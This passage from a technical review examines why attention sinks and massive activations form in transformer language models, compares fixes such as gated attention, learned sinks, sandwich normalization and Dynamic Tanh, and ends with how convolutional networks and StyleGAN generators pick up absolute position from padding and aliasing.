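Ran-Milo also proves that, without normalization, the task doesn't need a sink. ReLU attention replaces negative scores with zero and, in this version, divides the rest by the number of tokens so far, excluding the start token, so the weights can all be zero. A single layer can then solve the task exactly, with no attention on the start token except possibly at the trigger. Trained models with softmax attention developed sinks, while those with ReLU attention solved the task about as well without them. The proof that softmax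 attention needs a sink also applies to any attention whose weights always sum to at least some positive constant, provided that adding a token never increases the weight on another.

The theorem covers models made only of attention layers, with one head per layer and no residual connections. It also requires an output of almost exactly zero, which real heads may not need. Súkeník and colleagues object that Ran-Milo's task is unrealistic for language because any two tokens that occur together anywhere must also be able to occur at positions 2 and 3.

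Súkeník and colleagues prove a related result without that assumption. A head that must output zero for some tokens could average several value vectors that cancel, or attend to the token itself if its value is zero. Cancellation is impossible if the input vectors all lie on one side of a plane through the origin and the value matrix erases none of their directions. The matrix must preserve any direction that a later token needs to copy, which also prevents the token's own value from being zero. The head can then output zero only by attending to the start token, whose value they assume to be zero. Their measurements suggest that pretrained language models largely meet the geometric conditions.

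### Over-mixing and the cost of alternatives

Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* that sinks protect a model from over-mixing. Every attention layer averages information across tokens, and too much averaging would make the tokens' vectors so similar that later layers could barely distinguish them. This is compatible with the no-operation explanation, since a head that attends to a sink with a value near zero mixes in almost nothing. The risk of over-mixing would also help explain why it is often useful for a head to do nothing.

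The danger of over-mixing depends on the rest of the model, since residual connections and value matrices could counteract the averaging. Súkeník and colleagues tested this in four language models by replacing the heads' attention weights with uniform ones. The tokens' average cosine similarity rose significantly. About half the heads met a mathematical condition guaranteeing that tokens become more similar as attention spreads out, and few met the condition guaranteeing that they become less similar. Over-mixing is therefore a realistic risk in trained models, though attention doesn't always cause it.

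A head can avoid mixing tokens without a sink if every token attends only to itself. Súkeník and colleagues found that 9.5% of the heads in Gemma 7B and 0.6% of those in Llama 3.1 8B put at least 40% of their attention on this diagonal pattern.

One explanation for the preference for sinks is the size of the weights required. In a simplified case with n tokens with perpendicular vectors, a sink requires weights whose size is proportional to √n, while the diagonal pattern, in which each token attends to itself, requires weights whose size is proportional to n. With 100 tokens, the diagonal pattern's weights must be ten times as large. This is because a sink needs only one direction shared by all the queries, while the diagonal pattern needs a separate match for every token. The diagonal pattern also changes each token's vector, which may interfere with the head's other work. If the change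 is useful, it can partly offset the disadvantage of larger weights.

Weight decay, the penalty on large parameters, should therefore favour sinks. In Gu and colleagues' small models, the share of sink heads was 15.2% without weight decay and 41.1% with strong weight decay. In the larger models of Sun, Canziani and colleagues, removing weight decay lowered the share from 46.0% to 33.8%. Both results fit this prediction, but sinks still formed without weight decay, so it can't be their only cause. Removing it also made the larger model slightly worse, which might itself have reduced sinks.

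### Short contexts

Sun, Canziani and colleagues propose that sinks bias heads toward nearby tokens. They observed that, apart from the sink, sink heads mostly attend to tokens close to the query. When distant text doesn't help, such a head can put the weight that text would otherwise receive on the first token.

They tested this by changing which positions counted toward the training loss. If only later positions count, the model never has to learn to predict a word from a short context.

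| Positions that count toward the loss | Perplexity (lower is better) | Sink heads | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 256 | 12.4 | 42.1% | 5,411 |
| 1 to 1,024 | 10.6 | 46.3% | 4,442 |
| 1 to 4,096 | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| 1,024 to 4,096 | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |
| 1,024 to 5,120 | 10.1 | 8.0% | 42,365 |
| 2,048 to 4,096 | 10.6 | 1.2% | 7,193 |
| 2,048 to 6,144 | 10.0 | 5.8% | 30,634 |

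Leaving out the first 1,023 positions cut the share of sink heads from 46% to 13% with no loss of accuracy. Extending the maximum length from 1,024 to 4,096 had almost no effect, so sinks seem to depend on whether training includes short contexts rather than on text length.

A simple no-operation explanation does not easily account for this result, because softmax weights still sum to one at position 3,000 and many heads presumably still have nothing to add there. Long contexts may give these heads another way to add very little. If value vectors point in unrelated directions, the average of n of them is about 1/√n as long as each one. That is 32% for ten tokens and 3% for 1,000, so in a long context a head could spread its attention evenly and need no sink. This would also fit Ran-Milo's theorem, whose proof depends on the model outputting zero in short sequences. However, value vectors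 in a real model may have too much in common to cancel this well, and the experiment didn't test this.

The sinks might also have moved. Gu and colleagues trained models with a five-token prefix that didn't count toward the loss, and sinks appeared among all the prefix tokens, not only on the first. Leaving 1,023 positions out of the loss creates a much longer stretch of such tokens. Sun, Canziani and colleagues use Gu and colleagues' measure of sinks, which checks one position at a time, usually the first. This measure could miss the sink attention if heads divided it among many early tokens. Adding up the attention on all tokens with very short value vectors would show whether the heads no longer had sinks or had only spread them out.

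### Head size

The size of the heads affects sinks about as strongly as the training positions do. Sun, Canziani and colleagues varied the number of coordinates in each head's queries and keys and found that the share of sink heads rose steadily:

| Coordinates per head | Sink heads with 32 heads | Sink heads with total size fixed at 4,096 |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 4.1% | 11.0% |
| 16 | 9.8% | 30.8% |
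| 32 | 27.9% | 41.1% |
| 64 | 37.7% | 44.1% |
| 128 | 46.0% | 46.0% |

In the last column, models with smaller heads have more heads, so the trend isn't simply an effect of total attention capacity. Sun, Canziani and colleagues conclude that a larger head has more room to separate the sink's key from the other keys.

If the coordinates of d-dimensional queries and keys have a size of about 1, a perfectly matched pair has a score of d/√d = √d. For d = 128, that is 11.3, almost exactly what a sink needs to get 99% of the weight when 999 other tokens have scores of 0. For d = 8, it is only 2.8, which gives the sink less than 2%. Training can get around this limit by increasing the norms of the queries and keys, but weight decay discourages that.

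The head-size results concern how easily a sink can form, and they fit any account of what it is for.

### Sinks and compression

In the middle layers of many language models, the vectors of a text's tokens concentrate in a few directions. Researchers call this a compression valley. According to Súkeník and colleagues, Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues earlier treated compression valleys and attention sinks as two effects of massive activations.

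The values from LLaMA2-7B in the previous section show how strong this effect can be. A first token with activations of 2,557 and −1,507 has a squared length of about 8.8 million, while an ordinary token with 4,096 coordinates of about 0.5 has a squared length of 1,024. The first token's squared length is therefore more than eight times the combined total for 1,000 ordinary tokens. A measure of how many directions the text occupies would indicate strong compression even if those 1,000 vectors were as varied as before.

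The context-length experiment makes it unlikely that sinks exist to produce compression. Restricting the loss to positions 1,024 to 4,096 made the largest activation ten times as high, which should strengthen this kind of compression. Yet the share of sink heads fell to 13%. Adding an extra normalization after each block cut the largest activation from 3,818 to 520, but 44.7% of heads still had sinks. Sun, Canziani and colleagues didn't measure compression directly in these models, but if compression comes from massive activations, it can vary largely independently of sinks.

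### What information passes through a sink

In a head that is dormant for every input, a sink carries no information. It only satisfies the requirement that attention weights sum to one, while barely changing the output.

In a head that is sometimes active, the sink preserves the level common to all the other scores, which softmax would otherwise erase. If the scores of all 999 ordinary tokens in the earlier example rise from 0 to 5, the weights don't change without a sink, but with a sink whose score stays at 11.5, the ordinary tokens' total weight rises from 1% to 60%. The head's output then becomes about 60 times as large. The sink's score serves as a fixed reference, like the constant coordinate of 10 that preserved a vector's length through RMSNorm. Guo and colleagues found that sink scores barely vary with the query, which suggests that real sinks are steady enough for this. Here the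 sink is a bypass in the full sense, because the size of the output can depend on whether anything in the text is relevant.

Some sinks have value vectors of ordinary length, and each adds roughly the same vector to every token that attends to it. Fesser and colleagues trained a small transformer to select one token and add a rotated copy of it to every position. The selected token became a sink, and attention carried its content to the whole sequence. This does not bypass an architectural constraint, because attention is meant to move information between tokens.

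Fesser and colleagues found sinks of both types in DINOv2-G, a large image transformer. In the early and middle layers, many sinks had value vectors less than a fifth of the usual length. In deeper layers, other sinks had value vectors of normal length. They then changed the value vectors in pretrained image transformers and measured the effect on the final representations of the image patches.

As the no-operation explanation predicts, setting the short vectors to zero made little difference, while replacing them with ordinary values was much more disruptive. Setting the long vectors to zero changed the final representations substantially, so the model relies on what these sinks add. But replacing a long vector with the corresponding one from a different image had a much smaller effect than inserting an ordinary value. In the tested heads, these sinks therefore seem to supply mostly a constant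 and little information about the particular image.

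## What happens when the bypass is blocked or made unnecessary

Editing a trained network shows what it relies on, but not whether a network trained without outliers would perform worse. To find out, researchers have trained new language models in which the outliers can't grow, or in which another component can do what the outliers supposedly do. If outliers have a function, blocking them should make a model worse, and supplying the function another way should make them shrink without hurting performance. If they are only by-products of training, blocking them should not hurt performance, even without a replacement.

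Trained models differ in how much they rely on massive activations. Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, set these activations to zero in 17 models. Perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 5.13 to 8,977 in LLaMA-2-7B, but only from 6.08 to 6.23 in Phi-4 and from 5.49 to 5.52 in Gemma-3-12B. In OPT-6.7B it stayed at 10.99. Owen and colleagues found no clear way to predict which models would break. Shi and colleagues found that completely removing an attention sink made results worse, while moderately weakening it improved them.

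### Clipping

The most direct way to block outliers is to cap them during training. Qiu and colleagues did this in models with 2 billion parameters, trained on 120 billion tokens. When they capped every value in the residual stream at 10 or 100, training diverged. With a cap of 1,000, the loss jumped frequently and ended at 1.970. The uncapped model, whose largest activation was about 6,000, ended at 1.964. The capped model's perplexity was therefore about 0.6% higher.

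The divergence is weaker evidence than it seems for Qiu and colleagues' conclusion that outliers are essential for stable training. If a token's 2,048 coordinates are around 0.5, the vector's length is about 23, and adding a single spike of 100 would account for 97% of the new length. A capped model could therefore still give its first token a nearly constant vector after normalization. Sun, Canziani and colleagues also trained a good 7-billion-parameter model in which no activation exceeded 92. The cap itself may have caused the instability, because the gradient through any value above the cap is zero and can't bring that value back down.

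Clipping did far less damage in models with gated attention, which have weak sinks and few massive activations. Even a cap of 10 raised their loss by only 0.003. This suggests that most of the damage in the ordinary model comes from attention, and that outlier features, which gated models still have, matter much less. But outlier features may still work under a cap of 10. Twenty coordinates at 10 have a combined length of about 45, so they shrink the rest of the vector as much as a single outlier of 45 would.

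A gentler restriction is to replace the feed-forward block's standard SiLU, which has no upper limit, with a sigmoid, which never exceeds 1. This cut the largest activation from 6,000 to 1,300 and raised the loss by 0.011. In models with gated attention, which gives them another way to scale their attention output, the same replacement lowered the loss by 0.002. This is what we would expect if the sigmoid had raised the loss by restricting useful outliers. However, Qiu and colleagues report one run per setting, so differences of a few thousandths could be chance.

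### Gated attention

Gating lets an attention head shrink its output without a sink:

1. The head computes its weighted average y of the value vectors as usual.
2. A learned matrix W turns the current token's vector x into gate values between 0 and 1: g = sigmoid(Wx).
3. The head outputs g ⊙ y, so a gate value near zero switches off the corresponding coordinate.

In the earlier example with 999 ordinary tokens, a sink needed a score of 11.5 to reduce the output to 1%. A gate can do this at any text length with an input of −4.6, because sigmoid(−4.6) ≈ 0.01.

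*Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (Kim, Shin and Park, 2026) reports that the share of attention on the first token fell from 46.7% to 4.8% in the experiments that introduced this gating design. In Qiu and colleagues' 2-billion-parameter model, gating lowered the loss from 1.964 to 1.957 and the largest activation from 6,000 to 2,800. In Sun, Canziani and colleagues' larger model, the share of sink heads fell from 46.0% to 4.5% and the largest activation from 3,818 to 202, with almost no change in perplexity.

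A gate also adds parameters and changes how the model trains, so the sinks could have faded for some other reason. Sun, Canziani and colleagues tested this with gates that can't respond to context. Sinks remained in 42.2% of heads when the gates had the same learned values for every input, 41.1% when they depended only on a token's position, and 31.1% when they depended only on the word itself. All these models predicted text about equally well. Sinks therefore disappear when a gate lets a head adjust its output to the context but mostly remain when the gate can't, which is the best evidence that attention sinks have a function.

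The heads also need to be gated separately. One gate value per head reduced the share of sink heads to 6.4%, but when all the heads shared one value, the share was 31.2%.

The position of the gate also matters. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* cites an experiment with gates on the value vectors, before the head averages them. The largest activation fell from 1,053 to 125, but the first token still received 29.7% of the attention. A likely reason is that such a gate depends on the token supplying the value, not the token attending to it, so it can't switch a head off for one attending token and leave it on for the next.

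Kim and colleagues measured how the gates in a trained model with about a billion parameters affect two kinds of patterns in the attention output, those that follow the sink's attention weights and those that don't. The gates kept about 5% of the energy (squared size) of each kind. After standardizing each feature, which removes uniform shrinkage, the sink-related patterns kept 74% of their strength and the others 94.5%. Kim and colleagues emphasize this selective effect, but the overall reduction is much larger and is what the no-operation explanation of sinks predicts.

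### Gates and scales around RMSNorm

Gated attention leaves outlier features in place, as expected if they work through RMSNorm rather than softmax. Qiu and colleagues tried two changes to RMSNorm itself.

PreAffine multiplies each coordinate by a learned number λ before the normalization:

PreAffine(x) = RMSNorm(λ ⊙ x)

PreAffine multiplies each dimension of the residual stream by a factor λ before normalization. If λ is 7.19 for one dimension, a value of 12.5 enters the normalization as about 90, so it shrinks the other coordinates as much as an outlier of 90 would. Adding PreAffine to the gated 2-billion-parameter model reduced the largest activation from 2,800 to 640 and the loss from 1.957 to 1.954.

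The learned parameters are more informative than the loss. In one model, λ reached 7.19 in a single dimension, while the ordinary learned scale after the normalization was only 0.06 there. The product is 0.43, so the scale more than cancels the amplification. But the amplified value still increases the normalization's denominator, which shrinks every other dimension. If the outlier were an accident that later layers had to suppress, that would explain the small scale but not the growth of λ.

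GatedNorm supplies the rescaling with a gate:

1. RMSNorm produces y as usual.
2. A small learned matrix compresses y to 16 numbers, which pass through SiLU.
3. A second matrix expands them to one number per coordinate, and a sigmoid turns these into gate values between 0 and 1.
4. The layer multiplies y by the gate values.

GatedNorm adds 3.7 million parameters, about 0.2% of the model. In the gated 2-billion-parameter model, it reduced the largest activation from 2,800 to 430 and the loss from 1.957 to 1.951. The learned scales also stayed much closer to 1. The most extreme was 0.73, compared with 0.004 in a model without GatedNorm, so no dimension needed strong suppression.

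GatedNorm computes its gate from y, the output of RMSNorm, which no longer contains the size of x. The gate can therefore set the size of the output but can't recover the size of x. Outliers still shrink with GatedNorm, which suggests that they mainly set the size of other values and matter less for preserving the size of x. Some may still preserve it, since values of several hundred remain.

Qiu and colleagues also tried a single gate value per token, which is closest to what one outlier can do. This reduced the outliers about as much as the full version, but the loss stayed close to that of the model without the gate. Full GatedNorm therefore probably improves the loss because it controls each coordinate separately, which an outlier can't do, and not because it reduces outliers.

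The two changes differ most at low precision. In a 24-billion-parameter model, converting to 4-bit numbers lowered the average test score by 1.82 points without either change, by 1.36 with GatedNorm and by 3.15 with PreAffine. PreAffine only moves the large values from the residual stream into the normalization, and apparently makes the model more sensitive to rounding. Before the conversion, GatedNorm raised the average from 52.71 to 54.79, although almost 40% of that gain came from one of the eleven tests, a mathematics test.

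### Learned sinks

A model can also keep its attention sink in a parameter instead of a token. A learned sink adds a number b to each head's softmax:

wⱼ = exp(zⱼ) / (exp(b) + exp(z₁) + … + exp(zₙ))

The weights on real tokens can now sum to less than one. If S is the sum of exp(zⱼ) over the real tokens, their total weight is

S / (exp(b) + S) = sigmoid(ln S − b)

A learned sink is therefore ordinary attention multiplied by a gate. With 999 tokens at a score of 0 and b = 11.5, ln S − b is −4.6, the same value the explicit gate needed. A fixed b works where gates with fixed values did not because S depends on the scores, so the gate still responds to context. An ordinary sink with a zero value vector has the same effect but takes up a real token.

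OpenAI's GPT-OSS has learned sinks. Qiu and colleagues found outlier features in it, but no massive activations and no attention sinks on real tokens. Chen and colleagues' measurements, mentioned earlier, leave the absence of massive activations in dispute. The presence of outlier features fits the idea that they work through RMSNorm, which a learned sink doesn't change.

A closely related method gives each head an extra learned key and value, but models don't always learn to use them as a replacement. Owen and colleagues confirmed that the method shrinks massive activations in GPT-2, although the model did worse on a common-sense test throughout training. In a Llama-style model with a billion parameters, the largest activation rose from 1,416 to 1,512. Attention moved to the extra key in layers 3 to 6 and then returned to the token that marks the beginning of the text.

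### Normalizing the output of each block

Sandwich normalization limits massive activations where they enter the residual stream. It adds a second RMSNorm at the end of each block:

new h = h + RMSNorm(F(RMSNorm(h)))

Before the learned scale, no coordinate of an RMSNorm output can exceed √n, which is 64 for a vector of 4,096 coordinates. Applying RMSNorm to a block's output therefore stops the block from adding a spike of thousands in one step. In Sun, Canziani and colleagues' experiments, this extra normalization removed most of the spike's height but few of the sinks, and perplexity improved from 10.1 to 9.8. In a variant that normalizes the input only for queries and keys, the largest activation was 92 and 42.0% of heads had sinks.

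These models predict text well without massive activations and without a gate to replace them, so massive activations are only one way to build a sink. *What Makes Position Zero Special?* (2026) also describes a strong sink in a model whose hidden vectors are much smaller than usual. Shi and colleagues call sinks a downstream consequence of massive activations, which may be true of ordinary models but can't be true of every model.

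Sandwich normalization doesn't guarantee small activations. According to Owen and colleagues, several Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 models normalize both the input and the output of their blocks. Yet the largest activation in Chen and colleagues' survey came from a Gemma 3 model. The √n limit holds only before the learned scale is applied, and the scale has no limit. Owen and colleagues trace numerical failures in Gemma 3 to the output normalization, which produced values above 65,536, the limit of a common 16-bit format.

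### The disagreement over Dynamic Tanh

Dynamic Tanh, or DyT, removes the normalization statistics altogether. It replaces RMSNorm with a function that treats each coordinate separately:

DyT(x) = γ · tanh(αx) + β

Here α, β and γ are learned. Tanh lies between −1 and 1, so DyT squashes large values, but a spike in one coordinate doesn't rescale or otherwise affect the others.

Three groups have trained language models with DyT. The table gives their results and those for the other changes. The 2-billion-parameter models are from Qiu and colleagues, the 7-billion-parameter models from Sun, Canziani and colleagues, and the 1-billion-parameter models from Owen and colleagues. Lower loss, lower perplexity and higher accuracy are better.

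| Model size | Change | Largest activation | Prediction | Sink heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | None | 6,000 | loss 1.964 | not given |
| 2 billion | Clipping at 100 | none | diverged | not given |
| 2 billion | Clipping at 1,000 | 1,000 | loss 1.970 | not given |
| 2 billion | Gated attention | 2,800 | loss 1.957 | not given |
| 2 billion | Gated attention, clipping at 10 | 10 | loss 1.960 | not given |
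| 2 billion | Gated attention, PreAffine | 640 | loss 1.954 | not given |
| 2 billion | Gated attention, GatedNorm | 430 | loss 1.951 | not given |
| 2 billion | DyT | 73 | loss 2.216 | not given |
| 7 billion | None | 3,818 | perplexity 10.1 | 46.0% |
| 7 billion | Gated attention | 202 | perplexity 10.0 | 4.5% |
| 7 billion | Gates with fixed values | 1,922 | perplexity 10.1 | 42.2% |
| 7 billion | Sandwich normalization | 520 | perplexity 9.8 | 44.7% |
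| 7 billion | DyT | 153 | perplexity 10.0 | 61.0% |
| 1 billion | None | 1,416 | accuracy 50.3% | not given |
| 1 billion | Extra key and value | 1,512 | accuracy 49.6% | not given |
| 1 billion | DyT | 47 | accuracy 49.9% | not given |

The groups agree that DyT nearly eliminates large activations, but they disagree on how it affects loss. Qiu and colleagues report an increase of 0.259 relative to their gated model; relative to the ordinary model, the increase is 0.252. An increase of 0.252 would raise a perplexity of 10.1 to about 13.0, whereas Sun, Canziani and colleagues measured 10.0 with DyT.

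The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, probably explains much of the disagreement. Qiu and colleagues trained their ordinary model at a rate of 0.0043, but DyT diverged at 0.001 and worked only at 0.0005, less than an eighth of the ordinary model's rate. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained their standard model at 0.0003, so their comparison didn't require DyT to train at a high rate. Lowering the rate can hurt performance even with normalization. When they cut their standard model's rate to a quarter, its perplexity rose from 10.1 to 11.8, an increase of about 0.16 in loss. Qiu and colleagues' comparison therefore combines the effects of removing normalization and lowering the learning rate. Training their ordinary model at 0.0005 would separate the two.

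DyT also needs careful tuning. Owen and colleagues enlarged the initial word vectors, as DyT's developers recommend, and found that most choices for the spread of the initial weights gave drastically worse results. Two of DyT's developers, Jiachen Zhu and Yann LeCun, coauthored Sun, Canziani and colleagues' study, so that team probably knew how to set it up. Their runs may also have been too short for a difference to show. The figure in the study's text is 100 billion training tokens, but the listed batch size and number of steps multiply to only 10 billion.

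Gates recover most of what DyT loses in Qiu and colleagues' setup. With gated attention, DyT trained at a learning rate of 0.002, and its loss was 0.084 above the matching RMSNorm model's. Adding another gate after each DyT layer reduced the gap to 0.018. Part of this gain must come from the higher learning rate, which the gates made possible. The three studies suggest that rescaling by outliers mainly helps a model train quickly and stably, and that a well-tuned model can predict text about as well without it.

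### Outliers as by-products of training

In 2024, two groups examined the training process to find the cause of outliers. Sun, Canziani and colleagues report that Kaul and colleagues attributed massive activations and attention sinks partly to Adam, the family of optimizers used to train most language models, and proposed a modified version called OrthoAdam. He, Noci and colleagues studied how network design and the choice of optimizer together produce outlier features. Qiu and colleagues report that the second group found the outliers persisted even without the learned scales of layer normalization.

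Adam divides each parameter's gradient by a running average of that gradient's size, so a parameter with a tiny but steady gradient changes about as fast as one with a large gradient. McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026), in *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, measured this effect in Pythia, a family of open language models. The raw gradient that maintained the large coordinates was about a hundred times too weak to offset weight decay, but it was strong enough after Adam's division.

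Outliers also line up with single coordinates because of Adam. The architecture gives a single coordinate little special status, since rotating all the vectors in the residual stream and adjusting the weights to match would leave a transformer's output nearly unchanged. Adam treats each coordinate separately because its division works coordinate by coordinate. McClendon and colleagues cite a 1.4-billion-parameter model without the usual outliers, which other researchers trained on a trillion tokens with a different optimizer.

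Outliers could still have a function. RMSNorm's denominator depends on the length of the whole vector, which rotation doesn't change. An outlier of 90 in one coordinate has the same effect on the denominator as a value of about 2 in each of 2,048 coordinates, none of which would stand out. A model trained without Adam could therefore rescale its vectors in the same way while keeping its largest activation small. Ruling this out would require looking for a large component in any direction, not only along single coordinates.

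Residual connections also contribute to extreme activations. In *The Quantization Benefits of Residual-Free Transformers*, Ji, Sabanayagam and colleagues (2026) measured how often these values occur. Replacing Adam with the KL Shampoo optimizer made them rarer, but they nearly disappeared only when the researchers also removed the residual connections and started from weight matrices that preserve length. The resulting model averaged 43.5% accuracy on eight tests, compared with 45.2% for a model with residual connections and the same optimizer. With 8-bit weights and activations, the model without residual connections did better, scoring 42.9% compared with 40.2%.

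Ji and colleagues' result fits both views. In an ordinary transformer, the size of a block's output determines how much the block changes the residual stream. Without residual connections, the next normalization erases that size, so controlling it matters much less, and outliers that serve this purpose should disappear.

The height of massive activations is the clearest case of a by-product. Switching off weight decay more than tripled it in Sun, Canziani and colleagues' model without improving the model's predictions. McClendon and colleagues describe the height as a balance between growth driven by the optimizer and shrinkage from weight decay. In their 51-million-parameter model, it was roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the weight decay strength, so four times the decay halves the height. Owen and colleagues lowered it another way, by repeatedly rescaling the weights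 to keep their spread at a chosen value. This cut the largest activation from 1,416 to 235 and raised accuracy from 50.3% to 52.5%.

A tall spike may still affect training by weakening gradients. On the backward pass, RMSNorm divides the gradient by the root mean square of the token's vector. In the earlier example from LLaMA2-7B, the spikes raised the root mean square from 0.5 to 46.4, which would weaken the gradient by a factor of about 93. This could be useful at an attention sink, where gradients from thousands of later tokens add up. McClendon and colleagues describe an experiment in which other researchers weakened these gradients directly. Massive activations shrank, but the sinks remained. On this account, massive activations protect training from the large gradients that build up at sinks, and do little for the model's predictions.

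Another possible source is the average of the token vectors. *Transformer MLP Gate Thresholds Are Couplings to a Carried Reference Direction* (2026) cites a finding by Cao and colleagues that the largest outliers late in training come mostly from a constant shift shared by the tokens. A constant reference value would look like a shared shift, but such a shift could also be an accident, and this finding alone isn't enough to tell which it is.

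### Gradient flow through softmax

Attention sinks have a by-product explanation of their own. Varre, Rofin and Flammarion (2026), in *Gradient Flow Polarizes Softmax Outputs towards Low-Entropy Solutions*, studied a simplified attention head that learns its scores aᵢ and its value vectors directly. Let sᵢ be the softmax weights, and let uᵢ measure how far value vector i points in the direction that lowers the loss. Training by very small gradient steps then changes them at these rates:

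rate of change of uᵢ ∝ sᵢ

rate of change of aᵢ ∝ sᵢ · (uᵢ − ū), where ū = s₁u₁ + … + sₙuₙ

Suppose two tokens each have a weight of 0.5, with u₁ = 1.0 and u₂ = 0.8. The average ū is 0.9, so the first token's score rises and the second's falls. The first token now has more weight, so u₁ grows faster than u₂ and the gap widens. For a standard classification loss, Varre and colleagues prove that one token eventually receives all the weight, even though many other solutions are equally good. With a loss that measures the distance to a fixed target, the gradient fades sooner and the weights become only partly concentrated. They observed no such concentration when a sigmoid replaced softmax, because a sigmoid doesn't compare each token with an average.

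They also compared two released 7-billion-parameter models, one with softmax and one with sigmoid attention, and found that the softmax heads concentrated their attention much more. This is good evidence that softmax training favours concentrated attention in general.

This mechanism explains typical attention sinks less well. In the simplified head, the winning token's value vector grows in the useful direction because all the output comes to depend on it, but in language models the sink's value vector is usually close to zero. The mechanism may better describe the less common sinks that have long value vectors and add roughly the same vector everywhere. Gated attention is also difficult to reconcile with it, because gated models still learn scores and values together through softmax, yet few of their heads have sinks. But Kim and colleagues show that the gate reduces the gradients that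 reach the sink's value vector, so the gate might also weaken the mechanism.

### Judging function case by case

A convincing test of whether an outlier serves a proposed function would involve training several models with the same optimizer and a suitable learning rate for each. One model would have added parts that perform the function another way, and a control would have nearly the same parts without that function. If the outlier serves that function, it should shrink in the first model and remain in the control.

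Attention sinks nearly pass this test, because gates that respond to context remove them, while gates that don't respond leave most of them in place. Even so, contexts that don't need a sink may be common. Sinks were also rare in models without gates when the training loss included only predictions with at least 1,023 preceding tokens.

The evidence about outlier features is suggestive. GatedNorm shrinks them. RMSNorm's ordinary learned scale can serve as a rough control, since it is a gate with fixed values and outliers still form with it. A closer control would keep GatedNorm's extra matrices but feed them something unrelated to the text, such as the token's position. It would also help to know whether a model with GatedNorm still has a large component spread over many coordinates.

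Massive activations are mostly unnecessary for prediction. Sandwich normalization removes them without adding a gate, and the model gets slightly better. They help ordinary models form attention sinks and may keep gradients under control, but models can do both in other ways.

StyleGAN's droplets haven't had such a test, because demodulation blocked the spike and replaced its supposed function in a single step.

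### Use in released models

Two open-weight models from 2025 use these replacements. Qwen3-Next, from Alibaba's Qwen team, has gated attention, and GPT-OSS has learned sinks. Qiu and colleagues found that the largest activation in Qwen3-Next's residual stream was only 38.5 and that its sinks were weaker than those of the other models they examined. Dimension 1572 was still larger than all the others at most tokens.

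These models don't have GatedNorm. Adding it slows the training of a 2-billion-parameter model by about 5%. *What Makes Position Zero Special?* notes that the extra layer in gated attention increases the memory needed for training.

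## Constraints bypassed without a normalization layer

Training can also get around constraints other than normalization. A convolutional network should respond to an object in the same way wherever it appears, but the activations of trained networks depend on absolute position, even without a normalization layer.

### Position from the edges of an image

A convolutional layer applies the same filters everywhere, so moving an object moves the layer's response by the same amount and otherwise leaves it unchanged. If the network then keeps only the highest response in each feature map, the result shouldn't depend on where the object is. The edges of the image break this rule, because a filter centred on an edge pixel extends past the image and most networks fill in the missing values with zeros (zero padding).

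Kayhan and van Gemert (2020), in *On Translation Invariance in CNNs*, showed that a single convolutional layer can use zero padding to detect absolute position. They placed the same patch in the top left or bottom right of a black image. A network with one 5×5 filter, zero padding and a maximum over the whole feature map distinguished the two positions perfectly.

A row of five pixels shows how this can work. Suppose a filter copies each value one place to the right:

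(1, 0, 0, 0, 0) becomes (0, 1, 0, 0, 0), with a maximum of 1

(0, 0, 0, 0, 1) becomes (0, 0, 0, 0, 0), with a maximum of 0

The response to the last pixel would fall outside the row, so the layer discards it. Stacking several such layers can discard objects farther from the edge. When Kayhan and van Gemert added a border 128 pixels wide, ResNet-18 could still distinguish the two positions. In an ordinary image of 224 by 224 pixels, no pixel is more than 112 pixels from an edge.

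Networks trained only to recognize objects also encode position. In *How Much Position Information Do Convolutional Neural Networks Encode?*, Islam, Jia and Bruce (2020) froze two such networks and trained one small extra layer on their activations to output the same left-to-right brightness gradient for every photograph. The layer's output had a correlation of 0.01 with the target when it received the photographs directly, 0.74 when it received activations from VGG16, and 0.93 when it received activations from ResNet-152. The correlations with network activations were slightly higher on black images, which have no content that could indicate position.

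Removing the padding from VGG16 cut the correlation to 0.38. This is good evidence that padding supplies much of the information, although part of the drop may have occurred because the weights had adapted to padding during training.

Kayhan and van Gemert also tested whether networks use position when they shouldn't. They trained small networks to judge whether a red block was to the left or right of a green one. In training, the pairs with red on the left were near the top of the image and the others near the bottom. Half of the tests kept this arrangement and half swapped it:

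| Treatment of edges | Accuracy, same arrangement | Accuracy, swapped arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| No padding | 100.0% | 0.2% |
| Zero padding | 99.8% | 8.4% |
| Padding copied from the opposite edge | 73.7% | 73.7% |
| Full convolution | 89.7% | 89.7% |

Full convolution slides each filter outward until it barely overlaps the image, so it applies every filter weight to every pixel. This made the networks insensitive to position. Without padding, the network was sensitive to position and gave the wrong answer almost every time after the swap.

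That last result seems to contradict *Position, Padding and Predictions* (Islam, Kowal and colleagues, 2021), which reports that networks without padding can't encode position, but the two studies measure different things. Without padding, every output value is the same function of the patch beneath it, so no single value can indicate where it is. The maximum over the whole map can still depend on position, because a filter covers an edge pixel in fewer alignments than a central one. An object near the edge may fail to produce a response that it would produce in the middle.

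Full convolution raised the accuracy of a ResNet-50 classifier from 26.4% to 31.1% when there were only 50 training images per class, but it made little difference when data was plentiful. Training took about 15% longer. Position can also be useful, since the sky is usually at the top of a photograph. When Islam, Jia and Bruce trained VGG16 to label every pixel with the kind of object it belongs to, removing the padding cut the score from 23.1% to 12.3%.

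### Texture that sticks to the pixel grid

Demodulation removed the droplets from StyleGAN's pictures, but StyleGAN2 had another flaw. When a generated head turned, much of the detail in its hair or fur stayed at the same pixel coordinates. In *Alias-Free Generative Adversarial Networks*, Karras, Aittala and colleagues (2021) traced this to unintended sources of position information: image borders, the random noise added at each pixel, and aliasing.

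Aliasing occurs when a grid is too coarse to capture a signal's detail, which then appears as a false pattern tied to the grid. Most crudely, the generator can double its 4×4 starting grid by copying each value into a 2×2 block. Later filters can distinguish even pixels from odd because values change only at every second boundary. Each doubling supplies one binary digit of a pixel's coordinate, and eight doublings enlarge the grid from 4 to 1,024 pixels per side. Smoother enlargement makes the pattern fainter, but Karras and colleagues found that the network could amplify even very slight aliasing and combine it across scales. Nonlinear functions such as ReLU also cause aliasing because they put sharp corners into a smooth signal.

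To measure the problem, they shifted the generator's input and compared the result with a shifted copy of the original picture. The score is

10 · log₁₀(I² / mean squared difference)

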